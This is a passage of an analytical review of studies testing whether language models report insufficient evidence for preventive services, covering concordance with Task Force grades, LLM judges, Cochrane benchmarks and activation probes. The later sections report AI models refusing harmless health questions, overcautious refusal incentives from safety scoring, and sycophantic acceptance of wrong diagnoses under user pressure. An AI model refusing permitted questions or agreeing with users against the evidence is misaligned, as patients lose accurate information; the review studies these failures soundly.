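In 2025, only 78 answers fell into the other three categories combined, but the judge accepted between about 400 and 460 answers as matches for I statements. Most of those matches must therefore also have counted as equivocation, and few can have counted as plain statements that the evidence is lacking. The 28.33% figure may overstate how often a user would have learned that the evidence is insufficient.

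By the same arithmetic, outright endorsements were rare. More than 1,000 answers failed to match an I statement in 2025. Even if these included all 78 answers outside the equivocation category and the 74 that the classifier could not place consistently, the great majority were equivocal.

But an equivocal answer can still lean one way, as the breastfeeding answer did. Suppose a chatbot describes the benefits of a vitamin D test in detail, omits the gap in the evidence and ends by suggesting a talk with the doctor. The classifier would probably label this answer equivocal, while a patient might take it as encouragement to have the test. The same label would apply if the chatbot declined to discuss the test and only told the patient to see a doctor, and it might also apply if the chatbot carefully explained conflicting studies before suggesting an appointment.

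Johnson and Gaissmaier defend the broad category, arguing that a model that sends the user elsewhere is not presenting its own answer as definitive. They also credit a reviewer with the point that such advice can protect and empower patients. Both points are fair, but the category is too broad to show whether a model turned "insufficient evidence" into an endorsement, a refusal or an absolute rule. The article does not report how many answers about services with an I statement leaned for or against the service, or how many declined to discuss it, so it cannot show which conversion is most common.

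### What happens when the user asks differently?

In the original prompt, the user asked for hypothetical advice and promised not to rely on it, a disclaimer that may have encouraged vague answers. In 2026, at reviewers' suggestion, Johnson and Gaissmaier tried five other ways of asking. In one, they removed the disclaimer. In another (the "iterative" prompt), they gave the model its first answer back and asked it to clarify or be more definitive. For the other three, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each rewrote every question to include examples ("few-shot"), assign the model a role, or request step-by-step reasoning ("chain-of-thought").

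| Prompt | Average concordance of the ten models | Highest concordance | Answers classed as equivocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with disclaimer | 67.6% | 87.77% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 84.71% |
| No disclaimer | 69.8% | 87.77% (GPT-5.5) | 50.80% |
| Iterative | 70.1% | 90.71% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 64.72% |
| Few-shot | 69.5% | 86.16% (GPT-5.5) | 98.13% |
| Role-based | 75.8% | 89.18% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 68.79% |
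| Chain-of-thought | 81.4% | 95.96% (GPT-5.5) | 72.27% |

The averages in the table give each model equal weight. Removing the disclaimer, a few sentences about how the user intended to treat the advice, reversed the order of the two best models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 87.77% to 80.58%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 81.29% to 87.77%.

Johnson and Gaissmaier conclude that models deviate from the Task Force mainly because they avoid definitive statements. The table gives only limited support for this. Removing the disclaimer reduced equivocation by 34 percentage points, but average concordance rose by only about two. Adding examples raised equivocation to 98.13%, and concordance also rose by about two points. In 2025, almost every answer was equivocal, whether or not it matched the Task Force.

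Reluctance to commit could explain why a model misses an A or a D. It explains missed I statements less well, because the Task Force does not commit itself in those either. A model can match an I statement without recommending anything, as long as it reports that the evidence is insufficient. The mismatched answers probably did not report this, though the classifier did not record whether equivocal answers did.

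Step-by-step reasoning helped every model. With it, GPT-5.5 matched the Task Force in 404 of 421 tests. Even if all 17 mismatches had concerned I statements, the model would have matched about 90% of the tests on those statements. A model can therefore do well on I statements, at least as this judge measured them. Step-by-step reasoning may help because a model that sets out the evidence before giving advice is more likely to mention that the evidence is weak. The study did not test this, and the rewritten questions may have differed from the originals in other ways. Patients are unlikely to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but a developer could build the instruction into a product.

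The iterative prompt is particularly risky for I statements, because a model that has accurately described the uncertainty may replace that description with a recommendation when the user asks for something more definitive. Five of the ten models matched the Task Force less often, or about as often, after this request as with the original prompt. GPT-5.5 was one of them, falling from 81.29% to 80.14%. Johnson and Gaissmaier report these results by model and not by grade, so it is unclear whether answers about I statements became better or worse after the request.

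### Asking for the letter instead of advice

In a separate task, Johnson and Gaissmaier described the Task Force's scale to the models and asked them to grade each service and population, which prevented them from answering with a general discussion. The models gave the official letter in 62.90% of tests in 2025 and 79.72% in 2026, better than they did when giving advice. In 2026 the best two models, GPT-5.5 and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each gave the official letter in 134 of 142 cases.

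The I grade was again the hardest in both years, though the problem had become small for the best models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash made only eight errors each, so each must have graded at least 50 of the 58 I statements correctly. Meta's Llama 3.3 8B matched 31.69% of the grades in 2025, which is lower than the 41% a program would have scored by answering "I" every time.

A model may produce the right letter grade when asked for it and still not use it when a patient asks for advice. GPT-4.1 matched 85.92% of the grades in 2025, but its advice matched in only 59.42% of tests. This suggests that some of the mismatches came from how it wrote advice, not from missing information about the grade. Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super, an NVIDIA model, showed the opposite pattern. It matched 33.80% of the grades that year but 59.40% of the recommendations, perhaps because a general answer can fit a recommendation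 even if the model has no information about the grade.

The letters that models wrongly give in place of an I could help show which way they err. An A or a B would endorse the service, and a D would advise against it. A C would be a subtler error, because it means that the Task Force has found a small benefit. Johnson and Gaissmaier report that models performed poorly on I ratings, but do not say which letter most often replaced the I. Even a full count would describe only the grading task, since a model that wrongly assigns a B might still give a patient a hesitant answer.

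### Can a language model judge the answers?

All of these results depend on GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts. Johnson and Gaissmaier checked its consistency with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For its two sets of verdicts on concordance, kappa was 0.8893 in 2025 and 0.9366 in 2026. These values are high, but they measure the model's agreement with itself, and would still be high if it misunderstood I statements in the same way both times.

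There is some reason to doubt GPT-4.1 mini's judgments. It was one of the models tested in 2025, so it judged its own answers along with the others, and in that year's grading task it gave the official letter in only 64.08% of cases. Judging is easier than grading because the judge had the Task Force's recommendation to compare with each answer. But it still had to decide whether "talk to your doctor about whether this is right for you" agrees with "the evidence is insufficient", and a lenient judge could reach a very different total for I statements than a strict one.

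The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the breastfeeding answer differently depending on its instructions. It called the answer a match when it could choose only between "match" and "no match", but equivocal when it had four categories. Johnson and Gaissmaier compare this to surveys, in which people's responses can change with the number of options.

They used a model as judge because they lacked the resources to have experts read thousands of answers, and they point out that experts make mistakes too. But checking a sample would have taken far less work and shown whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. Two clinicians could have read a few hundred answers about I statements and recorded whether each one reported the lack of evidence.

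Another limitation is that every simulated user described the relevant characteristics clearly and asked about one service. Real patients may omit their age, mention a symptom or ask whether a test is "worth it". The study also left out people whom no recommendation covers, such as the 58-year-old smoker who wants an aneurysm scan, so it cannot show how often models apply an I statement or a grade to people it doesn't cover.

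These limitations affect how much weight the study's conclusion deserves, and that conclusion changed between versions. Johnson and Gaissmaier's preprint, submitted in November 2025, covered only the first 28 models and stressed the importance of directing the public to authoritative sources. The published article describes the newer models as promising sources of preventive guidance but calls for clinical validation before anyone relies on them. The overall figures justify some of that optimism, but for services with an I statement, the average model tested in 2026 still gave a mismatched answer more often than a matching one.

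### Would doctors do better?

Johnson and Gaissmaier did not ask doctors the same questions, so it is unclear whether 40.68% is worse than a patient would get in a clinic. Doctors can also misread I statements, and they may have good reasons to depart from the Task Force's general advice for a particular patient.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors, but only on services with an A or B grade. It used a survey in which 137 primary care doctors had rated how likely they were to discuss each service with two hypothetical patients, either in a 40-minute visit or with five minutes to spare for prevention. Seven models then completed the same survey, each playing 137 doctors of varying age, sex and experience.

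The models ranked the services much as the doctors had, with an average correlation of 0.83 (1 would be an identical ranking). They followed the doctors' pattern 94% of the time when the doctors largely agreed about whether to prioritise a service, but only 21% of the time when the doctors were divided. In short visits, for example, 38% of doctors prioritised the relevant lifestyle services, such as advice on diet and exercise, compared with 8.8% of the simulated doctors.

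The simulated doctors also varied much less in their ratings than the real ones did, perhaps partly because each model played all 137 roles. None of the services Avnat and colleagues tested had an I statement, so their study doesn't show whether models are equally uniform on services that do. If they are, they could remove variation that the Task Force deliberately leaves to clinicians, for example in whether they check every teenager's blood pressure. A chatbot that leaned the same way in every conversation would in effect make that choice for all its users.

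### Mammograms after 75

One I statement covers mammography for women aged 75 and over. According to *It's something I'll do until I die*, a study of why older women in the United States continue to have mammograms, the randomised trials did not include women of this age. Screening can find cancers that would never have affected a woman's health, and a woman with fewer years to live has less time to benefit from early treatment.

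The Task Force makes no recommendation for this group, but other organisations do. The American Cancer Society recommends screening for women who can expect to live at least another 10 years, while the American College of Physicians supports stopping at 75 for women at average risk. A chatbot that told a healthy 77-year-old either to continue or to stop would be following one of these organisations, but a test based only on the Task Force would count both answers as mismatches. Some of the mismatches that Johnson and Gaissmaier found may therefore be accurate reports of another body's advice. A chatbot would still mislead the woman if it attributed that advice to the Task Force or left out the disagreement.

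Braithwaite, Karanth and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Accuracy in Providing Screening Mammography Recommendations among Older Women*, asked ChatGPT 17 questions about breast cancer screening and prevention in this age group. They asked each question three times, and a panel of specialists graded the answers by majority vote. The panel rated the answers to 11 questions appropriate, three inappropriate and two unreliable, and could not agree on the last. The unreliable grade took into account whether the content was consistent across the three attempts.

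Using human experts instead of a model as judges is an advantage, and repeating the questions can show whether the answer a patient gets depends on luck. But 11 out of 17 doesn't measure success at reporting an I statement, because the experts relied on their clinical judgement and the questions covered basic facts about breast cancer as well as the decision to screen. An answer could be appropriate without mentioning the Task Force, or inappropriate for a reason unrelated to the missing evidence. The test also dates from January 2024 or earlier, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

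*Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence based cancer screening recommendations?* tested ChatGPT with questions about breast and prostate screening. To make the questions less artificial, the researchers refined their wording with a panel of consumers. Some questions gave ages within the recommended range for screening, and others gave ages beyond it. Specialists scored the answers using a template based on the Task Force's recommendations.

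However, being above the age range for recommended screening can mean different things. The Task Force advises against prostate screening for men of 70 and over (a D rating), but makes no recommendation about mammography for women of 75 and over because the evidence is insufficient. A model that told both groups "screening is not recommended at your age" would be correct for the men but would mislead the women. To detect this error, researchers would have to score the two groups separately and check whether the answer to the women mentioned the lack of evidence.

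## Can language models recognise insufficient evidence for themselves?

A chatbot could correctly tell a 77-year-old woman that the evidence on mammograms at her age is insufficient by repeating the Task Force's I statement, without being able to judge the evidence itself. The Task Force publishes its grades online, so recall could also explain GPT-5.5's high score in Johnson and Gaissmaier's grading task.

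If a panel has rated a service and the rating is still current, a model only needs to recall it. For a new test that no panel has reviewed, or for the 58-year-old smoker whom the aneurysm grades do not cover, the model has to look at the studies and work out whether they support any conclusion.

Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly with reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation whose volunteers collect and assess the studies on a medical question. Cochrane reviewers often conclude that the evidence is too weak to show whether a treatment works, although they do not issue grades like the Task Force's.

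### Recalling what reviewers concluded

In *MedREQAL*, Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2024) asked six models 2,786 questions based on Cochrane reviews. The models saw only the question, so they had to rely on their training. They could answer that the evidence supported the treatment or refuted it, or that there was not enough information.

"Not enough information" was the correct answer to 2,057 questions (74%), but GPT-4 gave it only 946 times. It answered "supported" 1,835 times, although that was correct for 543 questions. One question was about programmes that help doctors manage patients who take many drugs. The reviewers had written that it was unclear whether these programmes led to clinically significant improvement, but GPT-4 replied that they "have been shown to result in clinically significant improvements".

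Mixtral, an open model, answered "not enough information" 2,030 times and had the highest accuracy of the six models, at 62.0% compared with GPT-4's 41.3%. A program that always gave this answer would have scored 74%, so Mixtral's result does not show that it could tell which questions lacked evidence.

Wang and Chen (2025) ran a similar test in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, with more than 8,500 Cochrane reviews and two OpenAI models. The correct answer was "No Evidence" for 1,054 questions. GPT-5 recognised 37% of these, and only 30% of its "No Evidence" answers were right. The smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 17%, and 19% of its "No Evidence" answers were right.

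Wang and Chen's two percentages imply that GPT-5 answered "No Evidence" about 1,300 times, which is more often than it should have, and that it often gave this answer to the wrong questions. This suggests a different problem from the one they describe, since they conclude that GPT-5 tends to give confident answers and reports uncertainty too rarely. Telling such a model to be more cautious might only make it answer "No Evidence" to more of the wrong questions.

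Language models also produced the reference answers in both studies, by converting the reviewers' conclusions into labels. GPT-3.5 labelled 74% of the *MedREQAL* questions as lacking enough information, while GPT-4o gave the equivalent label to only 12% of Wang and Chen's questions. Both sets came from Cochrane reviews of overlapping periods, so the reviews themselves are unlikely to differ that much.

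The way the questions were written may explain this. GPT-3.5 turned each review's stated objective into a question, whether or not the reviewers had answered it. GPT-4o wrote its questions from the whole abstract, so it could choose a reported finding. In checks of 100 examples from each set, researchers judged 92% of the *MedREQAL* labels correct and 86% of Wang and Chen's question-and-answer pairs fully consistent with the source. Scores from the two tests are not comparable, and neither set shows how often patients' questions lack good evidence.

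Wang and Chen also found that GPT-5 correctly judged 59.1% of the least-cited reviews and 79.1% of the most-cited ones, which suggests it was partly recalling well-known results. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the abstract of the relevant review, its accuracy rose from 60.3% to 91.6%. But the abstract states the reviewers' conclusion, so the model only had to read it. A chatbot that checks the Task Force's website also has to read a stated conclusion, which is easier than judging the studies.

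### Judging the studies

To test a model's judgement, researchers have to give it the studies and withhold the conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions that three annotators wrote from the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compares two treatments and asks whether an outcome, such as the rate of infection, is higher, lower or the same with the first. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind each finding and asked them to choose from five answers.

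| Answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher | The treatment increases the outcome, or may do so |
| Lower | The treatment reduces the outcome, or may do so |
| No difference | There was no difference, or no significant difference |
| Insufficient data | No study provided enough data to analyse |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data, but the result was too uncertain to judge the effect |

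"Insufficient data" and "uncertain effect" both describe cases where the Task Force might issue an I statement. "No difference" is closer to the finding behind a D grade. These matches are approximate because each question covers one outcome, while the Task Force weighs all the benefits and harms of a service together.

The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. On average, the models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", slightly worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model performed poorly. They seldom chose "uncertain effect" and tended to give a firmer answer. They often confused it with "no difference".

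One question compared infection rates under two policies for schoolchildren and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. One policy was daily testing while they kept attending school, and the other was 10 days of isolation at home. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. All 24 models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It also relied on figures for infections with symptoms, although the question covered all infections.

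If a model made this mistake about a screening test, its answer to the patient would be that the test makes no difference, when the studies were too poor to show whether it does. In effect, it would treat an I statement as a D. GPT-4's answer about patients on many drugs erred in the opposite direction, so models do not always replace uncertainty with the same definite conclusion.

DeepSeek V3 sometimes recognised uncertainty. One study of 87 premature babies compared two ways of monitoring feeding. Two babies in one group developed a dangerous bowel disease, and none in the other did. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to give the correct answer, "uncertain effect", and its response cited the study's small size and the rarity of the disease in it.

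### Were the models wrong, or the labels?

DeepSeek V3 also answered "uncertain effect" when the official answer was "no difference". In one case, three trials tested whether closing a small hole in the heart prevented strokes better than drugs did. None found a significant difference in its main analysis, but one found a benefit in additional analyses. DeepSeek V3 called the evidence mixed.

Polzak and colleagues suggest that the model was overthinking. They point out that reviewers typically rely on the main analysis, which compares patients according to the treatment the trial assigned to them. This criticism of the model's reasoning is fair, but the annotators used the label "no difference" even when the reviewers had reported only "no significant difference". A trial can find no significant difference because it is too small, as the Chichester aneurysm trial was for women. Some of the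 apparent confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" may therefore come from the labels. That would not explain the error about schools, because those reviewers called their result inconclusive.

The models may also have lacked information that the reviewers had. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies, and the models saw only abstracts of the rest. The annotators checked that the material contained the main numbers, but an abstract can report those numbers without mentioning missing data or other flaws. Strict scoring also added some errors. In one case, the scoring program marked a correct answer from DeepSeek V3 wrong because it was in bold type.

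According to Polzak and colleagues, the models lack scepticism towards poor studies. They base this partly on DeepSeek V3's accuracy, which was 92.45% when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer but only 41.21% when none did. This comparison is of limited use because the researchers also used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study supported the answer. For questions with only one study, they were close to measuring whether the model agreed with itself.

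A second experiment better supports their view. The researchers prompted the models to identify each study's design, patients and level of evidence before answering. This helped the five weakest models, but it made several of the best ones less accurate, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The instructions ranked studies mainly by type, with randomised trials near the top, which may not help a model detect that a particular trial lost many of its test results.

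### What about newer models?

The MedEvidence results date from May 2025, and several of the 24 models now have successors. Newer models may do better, so researchers need to test them before drawing conclusions about current chatbots. Matching the Task Force's advice more often does not show that a model can recognise insufficient evidence for itself, because it can match the advice by recalling it.

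Changing the prompt might also reduce the reluctance that Polzak and colleagues found. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to question whether each article provides "valid and sufficient evidence", and to lean towards "Uncertain" if the evidence looks weak or contradictory. An instruction like this could also lead a model to call good evidence uncertain, so researchers would have to count both that error and failures to flag weak evidence.

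Judging a body of evidence also involves noticing when several articles describe the same trial, since three reports of one small trial are much weaker evidence than three separate trials. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this skill in GPT-5.5. The model receives a medical claim, some initial evidence and two possible additions, and must identify which addition comes from a different trial or group of participants. The title suggests that a model may recognise that two reports share a trial and still give the second too much weight.

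### Errors on weak recommendations

Wang and Chen also tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association, which labels the strength of each recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence. Class 1 is a strong recommendation, 2a a moderate one and 2b a weak one, while Class 3 means the treatment has no benefit or does harm. Evidence ranges from Level A (such as several good randomised trials) to Level C (limited data and expert opinion).

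GPT-4o-mini judged whether evidence supported each recommendation and was right 94.0% of the time. Of its about 155 errors, 115 concerned Class 2b recommendations. By level of evidence, 81 errors concerned recommendations based on limited data, 20 concerned those based on expert opinion, and only three concerned those at Level A.

These are counts rather than error rates, so if the guidelines contain many more weak recommendations than strong ones, some errors would cluster among the weak ones even if the model were equally accurate on both. Still, the model made almost no errors on Classes 1 and 3, which suggests that weak recommendations were harder for it.

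Wang and Chen write that the model's uncertainty reflects the ambiguity in the evidence. But a wrong answer does not express uncertainty, so a doctor who receives one has no warning that the model tends to make mistakes on this kind of recommendation.

The model also rated the quality of the evidence from 1 to 5. Its average ratings followed roughly the right order but were very close together, at about 4.1 to 4.2 for Level A and 3.6 to 3.8 for limited data and expert opinion. Someone who saw only a rating of 3.7 would probably assume the evidence was fairly good.

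This test does not show how a model handles an I statement, because a weak recommendation is still a recommendation in favour. It does suggest that a model can have high overall accuracy on a guideline but poor accuracy on its least certain parts.

### Is the strength of the evidence recorded inside the model?

A model might hold information about the strength of evidence that does not appear in its answers. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) looked for this information in 22 open-weight models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations for 20,611 medical claims, each labelled with a high, moderate, low or very low grade of evidence, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict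 the grade from the activations.

The study measures success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC for "low" is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen claim labelled "low" a higher score for "low" than a randomly chosen claim with a different label. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Averaged over the four grades, the median AUROC across the models was 71.8%, so the activations contained some information about the labels.

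Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state the grade of each claim. Six of the 22 could not give usable grades without examples. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. The classifier's median accuracy was about 47%.

This gap is the study's main result, but it makes the activations look more informative than they are. Almost half of the claims in the test set (1,501 of 3,093) had the label "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the typical classifier. The classifiers could learn from their training data how common each grade was, while the models answering in words could not.

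Measuring correlation instead avoids most of this problem. The classifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.34 with the labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models' stated grades had a correlation of about −0.03, so they gave practically no information about the labels.

But the labels were often impossible to work out from the claim. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of automatically processed trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these claims by an automated estimate of each trial's risk of bias, then labelled the best quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low". One claim labelled "very low" is "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". An expert could not tell from that sentence how the trial ranked against thousands of others. A model that mislabels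 such claims might still recognise poor evidence when it can read the study.

### A signal in the wording

Tayebi Arasteh checked whether the activations contained any information beyond the wording of the claims. A much simpler classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9%. It did better than the typical classifier based on activations, and adding the activations did not improve it.

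The wording of a claim graded "high" can reveal its label. Of the 513 claims graded "high", 395 described medical reversals, established practices that a later trial overturned. These claims had a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for the Trialstreamer claims. One that the paper prints in full contains the words "This is a reversal of". A classifier could learn to identify such claims without any information about how strong the evidence was.

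The signal also failed to generalise to new material. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the AUROC fell to 52.0%, about the same as guessing. On medical topics the classifier had not seen, the median AUROC was 58.0%. Individual topics ranged from 38.7% for excessive drinking to 100% for cardiovascular disease, probably because some topics came almost entirely from one source.

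Tayebi Arasteh claims only that a signal exists and is largely lexical, meaning that it comes from the words. It would therefore be wrong to say that the models internally assess the strength of the evidence but fail to report it. Developers could still use the signal to flag weakly supported claims for human review, with an AUROC of 69.2%, but a classifier that uses only the text works about as well. The study did not establish whether other prompts would produce better grades, and it did not test closed models such as GPT-5.5.

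### A grade that mixes up D and I

The study's labels also do not clearly distinguish evidence against a service from insufficient evidence. The study included 122 claims based on the Task Force's conclusions, each labelled for the strength of the evidence and for whether the claim was true.

| Task Force grade | Certainty the Task Force requires | Evidence label in the study | Truth label in the study | Claims |
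|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | High | True | 12 |
| B | Moderate or high | Moderate | True | 35 |
| C | Moderate or high | Low | True | 7 |
| D | Moderate or high | Very low | False | 19 |
| I | Low | Very low | Uncertain | 49 |

The study puts D grades in the same evidence class as I statements, even though a D requires at least moderate certainty. Its label for C grades is also too low.

Giving D and I the same label would make sense if the labels measured support for using the service rather than certainty about its effects, since both grades offer little support. But the study does not use the labels this way consistently. For findings from the Community Guide, which covers public health programmes, it labels a strong recommendation against a programme "high" and a finding of insufficient evidence "low". Insufficient evidence is therefore labelled "low" in one system and "very low"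 in the other.

This problem would hardly change the median AUROC of 71.8% or the finding that a word-based classifier did better, because the Task Force claims make up only 0.6% of the graded claims. The problem matters more for the test of whether the signal carries over to the Task Force's system, because I statements make up 40% of the Task Force claims, and a classifier trained on the Community Guide's labels would have learned a different label for insufficient evidence.

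The labels also mean that the evidence-grade results cannot show whether a model distinguishes an I statement from a D, because a classifier that treated the two as identical would get full marks. The study would also count a model as wrong if it rated the evidence on screening for genital herpes, which has a D, as "moderate", even though that answer fits the Task Force's definition.

The wording of the claims also makes the task harder. The claim about herpes reads only "Screening for genital herpes infection", so a model has to guess whether it is rating the evidence that screening helps or the evidence about screening in general. The truth labels separate D from I, so researchers could use these claims to test directly whether models can tell the two grades apart. They would need to rewrite the claims as full statements and find more with a D grade, because 19 are too few for a precise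 result.

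## Why would a model turn no recommendation into a refusal, an endorsement or a rule?

A chatbot that can recall or look up an I statement may still tell the patient something different. Researchers have measured several tendencies that could cause this, such as refusing harmless questions, overstating research findings and agreeing with the user. They mostly tested other kinds of questions, so applying the results to I statements is an inference.

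Some possible causes lie in how developers train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text. People or another model then give its answers to many questions scores, called rewards, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training can therefore discourage a correct answer if the scoring gives it no credit.

### Refusing to discuss the option

If the healthy 45-year-old asks about a vitamin D test and the chatbot replies only that it cannot give medical advice, the patient does not learn that experts have looked at the evidence and found it insufficient.

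Safety training could lead a model to refuse if the judge penalises harmful advice heavily and refusals lightly or not at all. In an invented example, a judge gives 1 point for a useful answer, takes away 10 for a harmful one and gives 0 for a refusal. The model would then score better by refusing whenever the chance of a harmful answer was above 1 in 11. An I statement gives the model no official "yes" or "no" to repeat, so either answer may risk a penalty. This link between safety training and I statements is an inference.

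There is reasonable evidence that safer models also refuse more harmless requests. *OR-Bench* tested 32 models with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *OR-Bench* found a correlation of 0.878 between models' safety scores and their rates of refusing harmless requests.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues built a similar test for health. They had a model write harmless versions of 2,306 harmful requests, and kept the 31,920 versions that at least four of seven moderation models classed as not harmful. On the hardest 1,000 prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Gemini 3 Pro refused 46.9%, while Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

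These rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions, because the hardest set contains only prompts that at least 10 of the 30 models had refused. Some of the prompts are also odd. One asks how to reinterpret colours in skin images to support an "illusory" story about a pigmented spot. Fifteen models refused it, and a careful doctor might too.

Outright refusals are rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) examined 400 open-ended answers from each of four models in each of nine languages. None of the models refused in English. GPT-4o had the highest overall refusal rate, at 0.44%, and refused most often in Zulu (2%). In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, a model acting as judge found no refusals among 1,600 sampled answers, some of them to potentially hazardous questions. The tested models often followed misleading medical evidence instead of refusing.

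Whether an answer counts as a refusal depends on the study's definition. *HealMed* counted only answers that explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. A grading guide in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also counts answers that redirect the user without addressing the question, but not partial answers. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health support, defines refusal more broadly, including any failure to engage with a request in the way the context calls for. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) uses a five-point scale, on which a model scores 2 if it complies but adds an unnecessary disclaimer, and 4 or 5 if it refuses.

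A referral to a doctor can therefore be a refusal or part of a good answer. "Your doctor can help you decide" is useful after an accurate account of what is unknown. On its own, it leaves the patient no better informed, but *HealMed* might not have counted it as a refusal, so the near-zero refusal rates are compatible with the very high rate of equivocation that Johnson and Gaissmaier found. For a question like the one about vitamin D, a referral without the evidence is probably more common than an outright refusal.

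Health leaflets and websites often tell readers to consult a doctor, so a model could have learned such referrals from them, and safety training may not be the main cause. *HealMed* also points out that differences in refusal rates may reflect companies' policies. Or the model may treat "no recommendation" as "nothing to report".

Researchers could test these explanations by asking a model about two equally safe services, one with an A grade and one with an I statement. If the model withheld information only about the second, avoiding harmful advice would be a poor explanation. If it withheld information about both, the missing recommendation could not be the cause.

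Developers can also change how they score answers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe an OpenAI method that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its combined score is low. This should favour safe, informative answers, but for an I statement it would work only if the judge rated "nobody knows whether this test does more good than harm" as a helpful thing to tell a patient.

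### Endorsing the option

A model can turn uncertain evidence into an endorsement through small edits. For example, melanoma deaths in one region fell after the German skin cancer programme and then rose again. A summary might mention only the fall. A shorter version might read "skin examinations reduce melanoma deaths", which turns a past result from one region into a general claim. The model might then advise adults to have their skin examined. Each edit makes the text shorter or more useful to a reader in a hurry, but the final advice contradicts the Task Force's I statement.

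Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- made an unquantified claim about a whole group;
- described a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals with the originals, and found that the summaries had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, and 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. But summaries from three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared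 models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries from a medical journal's digest, and found that the models had nearly five times the odds of generalising.

These results are good evidence that several models available by March 2025 dropped qualifiers. They are weaker evidence that the models invented recommendations, because the most common change was from a quantified claim to an unquantified one, such as from "70% of patients improved" to "patients improve". Peters and Chin-Yee also measured departures from the source text, not whether the broader claims were false. The results don't show how often a model would drop "the evidence is insufficient". That phrase is the main conclusion of an I statement, so a model may be less likely to drop it than a detail about the sample.

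A user can also push a model towards an endorsement through sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that sycophancy is common in assistants trained on human preferences. This is plausibly because people give higher scores to answers that agree with them, so training makes agreement more likely.

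Recent models still accept wrong claims under pressure in medical conversations. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients pressed models for three turns to accept a wrong diagnosis. On average, models accepted it in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when it was close to the correct one. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted the close diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed, and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed in 2.8% of cases.

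The models gave in more readily when the patient's belief was plausible. The belief that an unproven test works is often plausible, and the model can't correct it by saying that the test fails, because nobody has shown that either. It has to keep saying that the question is open while the user argues for one side. Models may therefore be especially prone to sycophancy about I statements, but this is an inference, because a diagnosis has a right answer, while the net benefit of an unproven test is unknown.

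Sycophancy also depends heavily on the question and on who the user claims to be. In multi-turn tests, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. The odds were about 16 times as high for a question that often drew sycophantic answers as for an average question, but only 5.6 times as high for a model that often gave such answers as for an average model. A low rate of sycophancy on diagnosis questions therefore does not guarantee a low rate on I statements. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that large models resisted pressure better than small ones, though even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in.

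Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a hopeful patient's situation in *This Treatment Works, Right?* They gave eight models the same trial abstracts and asked about each treatment positively ("Does X work for Y?") and negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). A judge recorded whether each answer described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative question.

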